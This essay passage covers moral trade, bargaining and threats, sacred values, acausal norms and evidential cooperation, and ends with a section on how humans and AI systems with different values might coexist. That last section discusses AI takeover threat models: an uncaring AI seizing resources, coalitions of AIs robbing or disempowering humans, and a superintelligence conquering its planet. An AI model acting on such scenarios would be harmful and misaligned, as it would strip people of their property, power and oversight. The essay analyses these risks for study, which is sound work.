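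Pelc thinks governments already make such trades. While Norwegians cared only about working conditions in Norway, they could happily buy cheap goods from countries with lower standards. As they grew richer, they might come to care about Brazilian workers too, and offer Brazil easier access to their market if it raised its standards. Pelc reads many of the labour, human rights and environmental clauses in modern trade agreements this way. Critics say these clauses protect rich countries' industries from competition. Pelc accepts that this may explain some of them, but argues that others express real moral concern.

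The Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other rich countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil, is a clearer case. Brazilians may value the forest too, but they give up more by leaving it standing. In a similar deal in 1987, the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in return. More than 140 such swaps have followed.

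These deals need issues that matter a great deal to one side and little to the other. Pelc worries that political polarisation removes such issues, because people who once formed separate opinions about religion, the climate and vaccines now adopt their party's position on all three. A civilisation that treated every custom as part of one sacred law would likewise have nothing it could easily give up.

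### What each side gets if talks fail

Norway's offer of market access is generous if Brazil would otherwise keep the access it has, but a threat if Norway would otherwise close its market. Which one it is depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to build an artificial intelligence that would let the winner decide everything. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with even odds of winning, each side's expected value from the race is 50.

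The two sides can do better than a coin toss for everything because their aims aren't exact opposites. The ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. If both sides valued the result at 60, both would prefer it to the coin toss.

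To find a precise bargain, Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get *W*, the most the ecologists can get is 100 − *W*²/100. The welfarists' first 10 points then lower the ecologists' maximum by 1 point, and their last 10 lower it by 19. He applies the *Nash bargaining solution*, a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the result with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

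At even odds, the disagreement point is 50 for each, so the rule maximises

(*W* − 50) × (100 − *W*²/100 − 50).

The product of the two groups' gains is highest, at about 141, when the welfarists get 61 and the ecologists get 63. If the welfarists got 55, the ecologists could get almost 70, and the product would be about 99. If the welfarists got 65, the ecologists could get almost 58, and the product would be about 116.

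Now suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. They won't accept less than 80, while the welfarists will accept anything above 20.

| Ecologists' chance of winning | Disagreement point (ecologists, welfarists) | Nash solution (ecologists, welfarists) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50, 50 | about 63, 61 |
| 80 per cent | 80, 20 | about 89, 33 |

Tomasik calculates in steps of two points and gives the second result as roughly 88 and 34. Neither side's values have changed, and the same compromises are available. The welfarists get little more than half of what they got at even odds, only because they are more likely to lose a fight. Tomasik dislikes this but sees no way round it, since a stronger party can always refuse terms worse than what it expects to get by fighting.

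He also notes that some agents would refuse to compromise. If an agent's satisfaction rises with the square of its resources, half the universe is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so it would prefer an even chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. He thinks such agents are rare.

Both results assume that the two sides will fight if they can't agree. If the ecologists already ran the planet and the welfarists would leave them alone whatever happened, the disagreement point would be 100 for the ecologists and 0 for the welfarists. The ecologists would then have no reason to concede anything, unless the welfarists offered something outside the dispute, such as money. A civilisation that refuses on principle to interfere may therefore get worse terms than one that is willing to fight.

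### The Superhappies' offer as a bargain

The Superhappies' proposal has the form of a moral trade, since each of the three species would change its own ways in return for changes in the others'.

| | Gains | Gives up | Could refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superhappies** | Far less suffering in the other two species | Some of their simple pleasures, and their distance from baby-eating | Yes |
| **Humans** | Neighbours who share their humour and enjoy more complicated things | Pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble, and their own distance from baby-eating | Only after discovering how to blow up a star |
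| **Babyeaters** | Two more species that eat their young | The eating of conscious children, as well as pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | No |
| **Babyeater children** | They are no longer eaten while conscious | Nothing they would miss | Nobody asked them |

The offer is better for humans than refusing, because the Superhappies could change them anyway and might not take up humour in return. But compared with being left alone, it is a catastrophe for the many people who kill themselves to avoid it.

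The Superhappies' concessions are hard to explain as bargaining. The Superhappies would almost certainly win a war, so they are in much the same position as the ecologists whom nobody will disturb, and a hard bargainer in that position would concede nothing. The Superhappies might give up a little to avoid a war, because they would feel the pain it caused. But most of their generosity must come from their values, and humans would have no way to hold them to it if those values changed.

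The discovery about stars gives humans another disagreement point. They can now cut themselves off, though an enormous number of people would die. The Confessor uses this power to escape rather than to bargain for better terms.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest a way to tell trades from threats in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). After an ordinary trade, both parties can be glad that they met. Someone who is threatened will probably wish the other party had never existed, whether or not they give in. Victoria and Paul are glad to know each other, but most of the humans in the story would rather the Superhappies had never found them, so Akon's acceptance doesn't turn the imposition into a bargain.

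This test doesn't show whether the imposition is justified. A murderer would also prefer a world without the person who stopped him.

The Superhappies aren't extortionists either. An extortionist threatens to do something he would otherwise have no wish to do, so he has little reason to threaten a victim known never to give in. The Superhappies want to abolish human pain for its own sake, so humans' reputation for never giving in wouldn't deter them.

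### How much trade could achieve

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will ever converge on one moral view, even with the help of highly capable AI. They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of future, while a minority of utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took all the other galaxies within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

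Groups could also trade because some want resources soon and others are willing to wait, or because some dislike risk more than others. A single society might satisfy two views at once. If one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make such deals easier by finding them and enforcing contracts that neither side can break.

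Dividing up galaxies works best when each group cares mainly about what happens in its own share. A Mender with a thousand galaxies would still object to pain in the Keepers' only galaxy, but she would have enough to offer them some in exchange for reducing it.

The gains from compromise shrink if both sides value resources linearly, so that the thousandth galaxy is worth as much to them as the first, because neither side then has galaxies it values less than the rest. Similar views can also be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two peoples who think the universe should be full of worship, but of different gods, want the same resources for incompatible purposes, so either might find it easier to compromise with environmentalists.

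### Threats

The same concern for others that makes moral trade possible also makes extortion possible. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would spend on things he thinks are worthless.

Values with universal scope make this worse. The Menders mind pain everywhere, so anyone who can create suffering anywhere can threaten them. If they minded pain only at home, an enemy would have to reach their home to threaten them. As it is, the Keepers could breed billions of suffering animals on a distant moon and charge the Menders for each one they put to sleep.

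Threats matter most if someone carries them out. Suppose a given amount of resources can produce fifty times as much bad as good. Spending just 2 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats would then cancel all the good that the other 98 per cent could produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that threats could destroy most of the value of the future on any moral view that gives bad outcomes much more weight than good ones. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose their resources to people who will.

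A law against threats might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all groups would accept one or that it would last. They admit that they haven't studied the problem closely. Few people have written about it in public, partly because discussing threats may encourage them.

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future can be expected to reach about 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value. He thinks the prospect of trade is a good reason for optimism, but not enough to get close to the best possible future.

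### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that can work well even when everyone values resources linearly. Imagine a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. The essay calls the first an *idiosyncratic* good and the second a *consensus* good. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations.

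If they act separately, they all choose the simulations and get 1 unit of value each. If they all choose the consensus good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, or 1,000 units. By contrast, two parties with linear values who each adjust their own galaxy to suit the other can at best double what they get.

The consensus good is a *moral public good*, because people value its existence on moral grounds whether or not they contributed to it. In this example, the arrangement is worthwhile only if more than a thousand people join. With only two civilisations, each would have to value the shared good more than half as much as its own favourite project. The Keepers and the Menders might both help to prevent a plague, but they probably wouldn't contribute to much that was more ambitious.

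Each person would do best by keeping their own simulations while everyone else funded the consensus good. Contracts that take effect only if enough people sign don't solve this. If everyone must sign, one refusal ruins the deal, but if 90 per cent is enough, everyone hopes to be among the 10 per cent who don't sign. People might alter themselves to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours governments that spread power widely but can tax people to fund what they vote for. Civilisations that wanted the same benefits would need a common authority able to tax them all, and many would see that as interference.

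Taxes can also pay for interference. A million Menders might each care slightly about the Keepers' pain, but not enough to pay for a fleet alone. If their government taxed them all, it could fund the fleet, and each Mender might think it worth their share. British taxpayers funded naval patrols against slavers in this way. Forethought acknowledges that people may jointly fund things others dislike, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. It expects this to matter less than the gains because most people's values aren't directly opposed, though those of the Keepers and the Menders are.

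The argument also assumes that people will spend more on doing good if it becomes cheaper. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good it does. If that continued, they wouldn't spend more on the consensus good even if it became a million times cheaper.

### Whether people will trade what they hold sacred

People may refuse to trade what they value most, whatever they are offered. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, described in *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*. Atran, Axelrod and Davis report in *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution* that the participants included Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees, and students who did or did not support Hamas. The participants read about hypothetical peace deals that required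 painful compromises, such as exchanging land for peace, sharing or yielding sovereignty over Jerusalem, or giving up the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel.

The researchers varied what people would get in return and measured their outrage and support for violence. On issues that people held sacred, adding a material incentive increased violent opposition to the deal. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values. According to Library of Social Science (2016), the incentives in the team's research included large sums of money and guarantees of a life free from political violence.

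An ordinary seller rejects an offer that seems too low, and a higher offer doesn't make the seller angrier. In National Geographic's *In conflicts over beliefs and values, symbolic gestures matter more than reason*, Ginges argues that people dislike weighing moral commitments as costs and benefits, so they take an offer to trade them as an insult.

The team has found similar reactions elsewhere. E-International Relations quotes two of its members on a 2010 study of Iranians who regarded their country's right to a nuclear programme as sacred. These Iranians opposed giving it up more fiercely when the deal included substantial economic aid or lighter sanctions. The result suggests that a value can become sacred without a long history or any basis in scripture. But these studies all come from the same group, so they are weaker support than independent replications would be. They also measure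 what people say about imaginary deals, and someone furious at an offer in a survey may feel differently after ten more years of war.

*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* gives more reason for hope. The study used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to assess 256 possible deals, and found 55 that both peoples preferred to the existing situation. The most popular offered practical improvements in daily life, such as freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone and the release of prisoners. The common ground also included recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state.

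The two findings are compatible. A representative sample includes many people who don't hold the disputed issues sacred, while the experiments tested those who do. Offering people freedom to travel is also different from offering them money to give up Jerusalem. Negotiators can probably use practical benefits to win over the wider public, but they may enrage the people most likely to fight if they present those benefits as compensation for giving up a sacred value.

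Pelc surveyed 2,244 Americans in 2024 about trades like the one between Rebecca and Christopher. Eighty-six per cent said they would redirect a political donation to charity if a supporter of the other party did the same, and 73 per cent said so when the donations concerned abortion. A second survey, in the last days of that year's presidential campaign, still found 83 per cent in favour. Strong partisans were less willing (78 per cent) than moderates (88 per cent).

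Nobody had to give up money, and giving up a donation is much easier than giving up a practice. But these deals also avoid the insult in the Israeli and Palestinian experiments, because both sides make the same sacrifice and neither profits from it. When Pelc first told some people that members of Congress routinely trade votes, they became less willing to agree. He had expected the comparison to make moral trade seem normal, but it may have made the trade seem like sordid politics.

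Tomasik concludes that people may exchange one sacred value for another even when they won't accept money. The Menders would be foolish to offer the Keepers ships for their children's pain. They might do better by giving up something they held equally sacred, such as their rule that no young Mender should ever be hurt.

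## Norms among civilisations that never meet

The Menders can offer the Keepers a deal only if the two can talk. Many civilisations, if they exist, are probably too far apart to exchange signals. They can't invade each other, retaliate or sign treaties, but an agent with a universal-scope value will still care what happens on planets it can never reach. Some writers think such civilisations could settle on shared norms. It is less clear whether those norms would favour leaving others alone.

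### Agreeing without talking

Civilisations that cannot communicate might still coordinate if each knows enough about how the others reason. Suppose two friends agree to meet in Paris tomorrow but lose contact before choosing a time or place. Each tries to predict where the other will go, knowing that the other is doing the same, and both will probably be at the Eiffel Tower at noon. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a *Schelling point*, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Coordination of this kind is *acausal*, meaning that neither side's choice affects the other's, although each can predict what the other will choose.

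### Critch's case for boundaries

In stories about acausal dealings, two civilisations usually simulate each other and strike a private bargain. One makes beautiful paperclips for the other, which in return gives some animals happy lives. Andrew Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that norms matter more than bargains like this. Critch, an AI researcher, relies on four main premises:

1. Civilisations can coordinate by reasoning. If humans simulate aliens who are simulating humans, the nested simulations never end, but each side can write a finite argument about what the other will conclude.
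2. Norms matter more than one-to-one trades. A civilisation that works out what most others would value or tolerate can please many of them at once. It can also support a norm by refusing certain kinds of trade.
3. Simple norms are easier to agree on, because each civilisation has to discover them for itself. What is common also tends to become what everyone expects others to approve of.
4. Respect for boundaries is simple, and moral beings need boundaries in order to exist and function at all.

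He concludes that respect for boundaries is probably one of the norms. He thinks moral philosophers have long reasoned in roughly this way.

The reasoning looks circular, because each civilisation supports a norm only if it expects the others to support it on the same condition. Critch answers with a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* mean "everyone upholds the norm" and □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose everyone will uphold the norm once they can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Then *x* follows in six steps:

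1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* → *x*" is true too, because its conclusion is.
2. Step 1 is provable, so anyone with a proof of *x* can turn it into a proof of "□*x* → *x*". That gives □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By the supposition, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □*x* → *x*.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of "□*x* → *x*", so □(□*x* → *x*).
6. By the supposition again, *x*.

No civilisation has to wait for another to act first. But the lemma applies only to civilisations that already meet the supposition, and it works equally well for a bad norm.

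Critch uses *boundary* to mean an approximate causal separation between two regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch thinks many people find "copy this season's fashions" a shallower norm than "ask before you come into my home" because only the second is about a boundary.

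He gives two examples on a cosmic scale. Aliens should get humanity's consent in some form before visiting Earth. Civilisations with no causal contact with Earth should get consent before invading it with copies of themselves, or with their ideas and artefacts. Presumably they could invade only through someone on Earth who worked out what they wanted and built it for them.

The Superhappies would break this norm by changing humans, and a human army would break it by going to rescue the Babyeater children. But each child within Babyeater civilisation has a boundary too, which an adult crosses by eating the child without consent. Under the norm, the army should stay out and the parents should stop, but the norm doesn't specify what the army may do if the parents continue.

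A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* on LessWrong agrees that civilisations would reason about each other instead of running simulations, and that they should think about more than individual trades. The reviewer is less sure about boundaries, since Critch has offered few convincing mathematical models for them. Proofs are hard to find, and nobody has extended the logic far beyond simple games. Some norms could also depend on facts nobody on Earth knows. For example, if most civilisations hated logarithmic spirals, humans would not know they were giving offence.

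In comments on his 2026 essay, Critch said the idea grew out of mathematical work on agents separated from their surroundings by a boundary. He noticed that wherever agents last, their boundaries tend to be respected, "almost tautologically". That explains why a lasting agent needs its own boundary to hold, but it doesn't show that the agent will respect anyone else's, because an empire can keep its borders intact while overrunning its neighbours.

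### The Schelling version of a question

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) gives a fuller argument. The *Schelling version* of a multiple-choice question asks what a population's most common answer would be if its members answered separately, with little or no communication, and it was common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. The *cosmic* Schelling version asks this about a population that includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation.

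"Stealing is cosmically Schelling-bad" therefore means that most of this population would answer "bad" when trying to give the same answer as each other. It doesn't mean that stealing is bad, or that most civilisations avoid it. Critch grew up around communities where people trying to match answers would have called sex before marriage bad, although most of them were having it.

Larger groups can sometimes agree more easily. If ten strangers join the friends in Paris, each person can be more confident about the Eiffel Tower, because the most popular choice in a crowd is easier to predict than one person's choice. More of them will then think the walk is worthwhile, which makes everyone even more confident. Critch calls this the *Schelling participation effect* and says it starts only once people have some minimum confidence in the answer.

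He defines stealing as violating an agent's resource boundaries without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument has five steps:

1. The case for "stealing is bad" is easy to make. Any being or group with plans and resources needs some of them to stay where they are. Even a cell dies if its chemical pathways interfere with each other too much.
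2. The case for "stealing is good" is hard to make. Everyone would have to spend heavily on guarding against everyone else, and long-term plans would keep failing.
3. Very different minds could notice this difference, because the argument in step 1 is short and general.
4. Each would expect the others to notice it too, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer for anyone trying to agree.
5. So "stealing is bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer.

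Critch claims only that stealing counts against a plan, other things being equal. He gives most weight to norms that work at every scale, among individuals, groups and whole civilisations, because he expects them to help civilisations grow and so to be common in the population.

He admits that a simple argument can mislead. Suppose 20 per cent of the population answers "bad" to some question for a simple reason, 10 per cent answers "good" for a simple reason, and 70 per cent answers "good" for a reason too complicated for humans to follow. Humans might guess "bad" and be wrong.

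### What Critch says about interference

Critch is fairly sure that it would be cosmically Schelling-bad for another civilisation to arrive and demand, under threat of lethal force, that humans abandon their values. Civilisations can form larger groups, which need norms about how their members treat each other for the same reasons that a single civilisation needs norms against theft. He also thinks the cosmic answer favours mutually beneficial trade, and favours bargaining and consent over seizure. His method therefore supports non-interference and compromise over imposition.

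He describes cosmic Schelling-goodness as tolerant, because it includes norms about how strictly to enforce its own norms. It leaves local populations free, "to some extent", to explore their own ideas of what is good. In the comments he compares this to balancing the search for new strategies against the use of proven ones. He doesn't say how much freedom this allows. He also expects that invasions happen, and thinks Earth should probably spend something on defence, though he hasn't calculated how much.

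The method is least certain about practices that depend on a species' biology. Critch guesses that it is cosmically "bad" to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man, but the argument is more complicated than the one about stealing, because much of what humans believe about sex depends on their own biology and history. Civilisations would have similar trouble agreeing about the Keepers' pain, since some civilisations may never have felt pain. But they could all understand a border, so they might still agree that invading the Keepers was wrong.

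Killing is about as simple an idea as stealing, and Critch thinks it is cosmically Schelling-bad too. Invading to stop the Babyeaters from eating conscious children would therefore set one simple norm against another. Such a rescue would need an exception for war, self-defence or emergencies, and he doesn't expect easy agreement about those. By his argument, it is bad to invade to take resources or spread values, but the argument doesn't settle whether it is bad to invade to stop a slaughter.

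### Outsiders, missing questions and the powerless

One commenter on the essay objected that some civilisations would judge stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders differently. If Critch asked about them separately, a civilisation that robs foreigners might expect the common answers to be that the first is bad and the second is good. Critch replied that outsiders are insiders in a larger system, which theft between groups damages. He allowed that stealing from outsiders might still be less bad.

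His reply works best for civilisations that trade or fight with each other. Civilisations that never meet don't belong to a larger system whose success depends on how they treat one another, so nothing selects for the ones that respect distant borders. Another commenter hoped that successful civilisations would apply the norms they had learned from dealing with neighbours to civilisations they never meet, and thought this more likely if power was widely spread than if one company had taken over the world.

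Wei Dai doubted that every civilisation would ask whether stealing is wrong. He regularly shuts down AI coding agents that are going wrong and takes back their resources, and he doesn't think of this as killing or theft. A civilisation might work the same way if its many agents all served one superintelligence that had taken over the planet by conquest or by mergers made under threat. Such a civilisation might think stealing was good because asking permission wastes resources, or it might never consider the question.

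Critch answered that he chose "stealing" because it was the closest word for taking things across a boundary, not because humans care about it. The thought experiment stipulates that all civilisations are trying to answer the same question, but he did not assume this of real ones. This protects his definition but makes the result less useful for predicting conduct. Even if Wei Dai's civilisation could work out that "stealing is bad" was the winning answer in an imaginary game, it might see no reason to stop stealing.

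The strong may also have little reason to comply. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* pointed out that people are often nice so that others will be nice to them, a motive that matters less to an agent that feels safe. Such an agent might also decide that humans are too primitive to count. A commenter on the later essay went further, proposing that the cosmic answer would approve of exploiting powerless sentient beings.

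Critch disagreed, though he was less confident about this than about stealing. He thinks sentient beings would generally want a norm of mercy as a kind of cosmic insurance in case they ever became powerless. Anyone who can imagine losing power has a good reason to want such a norm. Critch also thinks it reasonably likely that someone outside our world is observing it and will judge humans by how they treat weaker creatures. The commenter replied that any such observers evidently don't care enough to step in.

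Another reader could see why norms would hold between beings of roughly similar power, but doubted that they protected grass. Critch answered that grass deserves some protection, though far less than humans do. On that view, a species as far below its neighbours as grass is below humans would have little protection.

### Serving many values at once

An approach now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* requires more of agents than respect for boundaries. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) argues that agents should act on a compromise among the values of everyone who reasons about such choices the way they do.

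Oesterheld begins with a game adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other nineteen people $2, while defecting gives the defector $5. Whatever the others do, defecting leaves a person $5 better off. But everyone gets $38 if they all cooperate and only $5 if they all defect. If the players know that they all think alike, someone who decides to cooperate has evidence that the others will too, so Oesterheld thinks they should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

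A large enough universe probably contains many agents who think alike but want different things. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent who loves art has already made her world nearly as interesting as it can be. Her world still has blood sports, which distant agents would hate, and she could reduce the suffering without giving up much of what she wants. If she does, she can expect agents elsewhere who care about suffering to make their own worlds more interesting, though she will never see them. Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft* that nobody needs to check what the others did, and that the agents she helps need not be the ones who help her.

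The LessWrong post *Babyeater's dilemma* applies similar reasoning to civilisations like those in the story. Ten civilisations have different values and a planet each, and they care about distant planets as much as their own. Each civilisation values a planet at 10 if the planet follows that civilisation's own best plan, 1 if it follows another's, and 3 if it follows a compromise. If they all follow their own plans, each gets a total of 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. If they all compromise, each gets 10 × 3 = 30, so they all do better by compromising as long as they stay apart. The post supposes that if any two of them met, the stronger would try to conquer the weaker and impose its values.

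Some commenters thought a single plan was unlikely to score 3 by everyone's values if there were many more value systems. But with *n* civilisations, the compromise only has to score above 1 + 9/*n*, which is 1.9 for ten and 1.009 for a thousand.

Commenters also raised a more serious doubt, that evolved beings would care so much about places they could never see. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a brilliant species who live in another universe with slightly different laws of physics and care only about Namuhs. Nobody elsewhere can do anything for them, so cooperation with them is impossible. The compromise can reflect only what agents want for places far from home.

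### Borders or a joint intervention

Universal-scope values gain a great deal of influence when the compromise leaves out what agents want only for their own region. Suppose a thousand civilisations, including the Keepers, have equal weight in the compromise. If a neighbour cured the Keepers of pain by force, they would lose 500 units, and 600 distant civilisations that hate pain everywhere would gain 1 each. The cure raises the total by 100, although none of the 600 will ever hear of it. They don't need to send an army, because whoever lives nearest can act for them all. This is Chang's worry about a huge population that mildly dislikes the customs of one small planet, applied to the whole universe.

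But distant civilisations may also care whether borders are respected. Oesterheld points out that most people who avoid killing also want to prevent murders in general, and many who avoid lying dislike it when others lie. An agent could likewise object to forced conversion wherever it occurs. If 300 of the remaining civilisations would lose 1 each from the invasion, the total becomes 600 − 500 − 300 = −200, and the neighbour should leave the Keepers alone.

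Evidential cooperation therefore supports boundaries only if enough agents want others to respect boundaries in places those agents will never see. Humans may want this. Oesterheld cites Sarkissian and colleagues, who found that people judge the acts of extraterrestrials and other cultures in a more relativist way than acts in their own society. But he also cites evidence that people give more weight to their moral views when they think abstractly, as they tend to do about distant things, so they might be keener to see wrongs put right. We can infer little from this about what other species want.

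If nearly every civilisation abhorred a practice such as the Babyeaters' eating of their conscious children, the compromise could favour joint intervention, provided the war didn't do more harm than the practice. The wishes of the Babyeaters, and those of their children, would count directly only if the group in question reasoned superrationally. Children who didn't reason this way would have to rely on strangers caring about them.

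In practice, Oesterheld recommends moral pluralism, more moral reflection, and cooperation with agents one can actually meet. He also warns against deciding too quickly what others would want if they thought harder. He could assume that people who want to preserve wild nature would change their minds if they understood how much animals suffer in it, but they could just as easily say that he has never properly appreciated its beauty. A Mender who believes that every Keeper would give up pain after enough reflection is making the same mistake, and could use that belief to justify an invasion as being for the Keepers' own good.

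In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the idea should guide humans or early AI systems. He thinks agents' decisions may correlate much more closely with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If a Mender's choice is evidence mainly about what other Menders will do, her sparing the Keepers suggests that Menders elsewhere are sparing their own neighbours, which is bad by her values.

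## Humans and AIs with different values

If AIs come to form a society with goals of its own, it will share land, energy and perhaps courts with humans, rather than being light years away. Writers on AI disagree about whether two societies this close could tolerate each other.

### Law before values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson describes asking his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak ones that were stupid, easily killed and without values of their own. Experts at a workshop he attended were willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought law was more important than values.

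Hanson compares the question to choosing a country to move to. An emigrant would look for somewhere where people valued her skills, sold useful things cheaply and protected her from thieves and murderers. She would be unlikely to choose it by surveying the inhabitants' values. Likewise, as long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want capable, law-abiding ones to trade with. Once robots are far ahead, the choice is more like picking a country to retire to. Humans will have little to sell, but they can live on what they own if the robots respect property. Hanson thinks this could last if the robots use the same law to keep the peace with humans as they use among themselves.

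Hanson admits that people may have "meddling preferences", his term for nosy ones, but expects peace and prosperity to matter much more. That seems right for someone who merely finds her neighbours odd, but a Mender who retired among the Keepers might be safe and comfortable and still find life there unbearable, because the children next door would be in pain. Hanson's argument therefore works only if both humans and robots have fairly weak preferences about how others live, and he gives little reason to expect this of robots.

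One reader asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and said that any such law would need effective ways to stop anyone from centralising power. Another asked why engineers who could make robots obey the law wouldn't give them other good values.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested an ambitious version of that second idea. He proposed aiming for AI systems that people could prove would have benign values, as would every system descended from them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson thinks that even attempting this would require very strict controls. He would rather have older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, under legally enforced contracts. This leaves open who could enforce a contract against the most powerful party.

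### Power without niceness

Yudkowsky, who wrote *Three Worlds Collide*, is much less hopeful. His best-known example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It doesn't hate people, but it could use the atoms in their bodies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, explains that in Yudkowsky's picture only ethics or hard power can make a boundary hold, and such AIs will have all the power and none of the ethics. The argument needs three premises:

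- The AI gives no weight to what others want, except as a means to its own goal.
- It always has a use for more matter and energy, so it gains by taking what others own.
- It is so much stronger than everyone else that nobody can make it pay for doing so.

Yudkowsky thinks niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and doesn't expect AIs to have it by default. In an interview, he asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who practise something like factory farming. He accepted that Fridman, being nice, would not simply slaughter them to escape.

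Hanson has since accused people who worry about AI of treating it as an alien "other". In a companion essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument that AIs will think and act roughly as humans do because companies will build them to fill roles designed for humans, and that law and social pressure will also restrain them. Carlsmith thinks this needs more support, because an AI can do a human's job without sharing human values, and the laws that protect people may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

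A reader replied that Hanson also doubts that AIs would all take the same side. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. Another reader answered that even if AIs didn't unite, the outcome for humans could be the same. Both points are reasonable. The paperclip argument is about one agent that nobody can resist, which is different from a world of many AIs, but humans could still lose everything if AIs fought each other and ignored them.

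### Whether law could protect the weak

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a LessWrong post, examines how Hanson's proposal could work if the AIs had no sympathy for humans. Its author at first thought law would protect humans only from AIs of about their own ability, but later became somewhat more hopeful. Without law, the strongest coalition can rob everyone else. Law prevents this when a very large group commits to defending whoever is under attack, so that even strong robbers face a stronger opponent.

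Two things that hold together a group of humans and AIs with different values don't depend on human nature. Anyone who wants to turn the group against a minority has to recruit a majority in secret, and everyone they approach has a reason to report the plot. A successful plot also sets a precedent, so those who took part may be the next victims.

Suppose humans own 1 per cent of everything and have almost no power, while a hundred equally strong AIs share the other 99 per cent. Fifty-one AIs plan to rob the humans and divide the proceeds. Each would gain about 0.02 per cent of everything, but could lose its own share of about 1 per cent if the others later robbed it. Joining would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of being robbed by less than about 2 percentage points. If humans owned half of everything, each AI would gain much more, and joining would be worthwhile even with a 60 per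 cent risk. So if greed were the AIs' only motive, humans might be safer with a small share.

Nosy preferences weaken this protection. The fifty-one AIs would have to divide any stolen property, but if they all hated some human practice, each would get the full benefit of ending it. They might also fear the precedent less, because an AI that didn't follow the practice would have no reason to think it would be targeted next.

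The LessWrong post warns that a clear line between the victims and everyone else makes it easier for people to expect others to join an attack, and lets them treat it afterwards as a special case. Its author therefore hopes for many different kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, with friendships and trade across the divisions. The author calls separate legal systems for humans and robots "terrible" because they would draw the line in advance. The author acknowledges that compassion and conformity may help to hold human societies together, and that AIs may have less of either. No law can restrain an agent more powerful than all the others combined.

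Salib and Goldstein (2026) use formal models to argue that today's law probably leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's selfish choice is to permanently disempower or destroy the other. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, which corporations already have. An AI with these rights could get some of what it wants by trading, and would have something to lose in a war.

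The proposal doesn't require humans and AIs to share values, which makes it attractive if people can't reliably build the values they want into AIs. But it would do less for an AI whose main complaint was about how humans live. Owning property would not satisfy a Mender AI, although it would give the AI something to offer in a moral trade.

### Tolerating people who like paperclips

Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI often make humans sound too much like the paperclip maximiser, as if each side wants to fill the universe with its favourite thing and they differ only about what that is. He points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Most people wouldn't do this, because their values include rules about how to treat those who want something else. He uses "nice" to mean giving other agents'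 preferences some weight for their own sake.

Niceness, as he means it, includes not killing or enslaving others, and helping them on their own terms when it takes little effort. This is less demanding than counting all preferences equally, a view that runs into trouble with sadists and paperclip makers. He thinks humans should try to be the sort of agents that aliens wouldn't dread creating.

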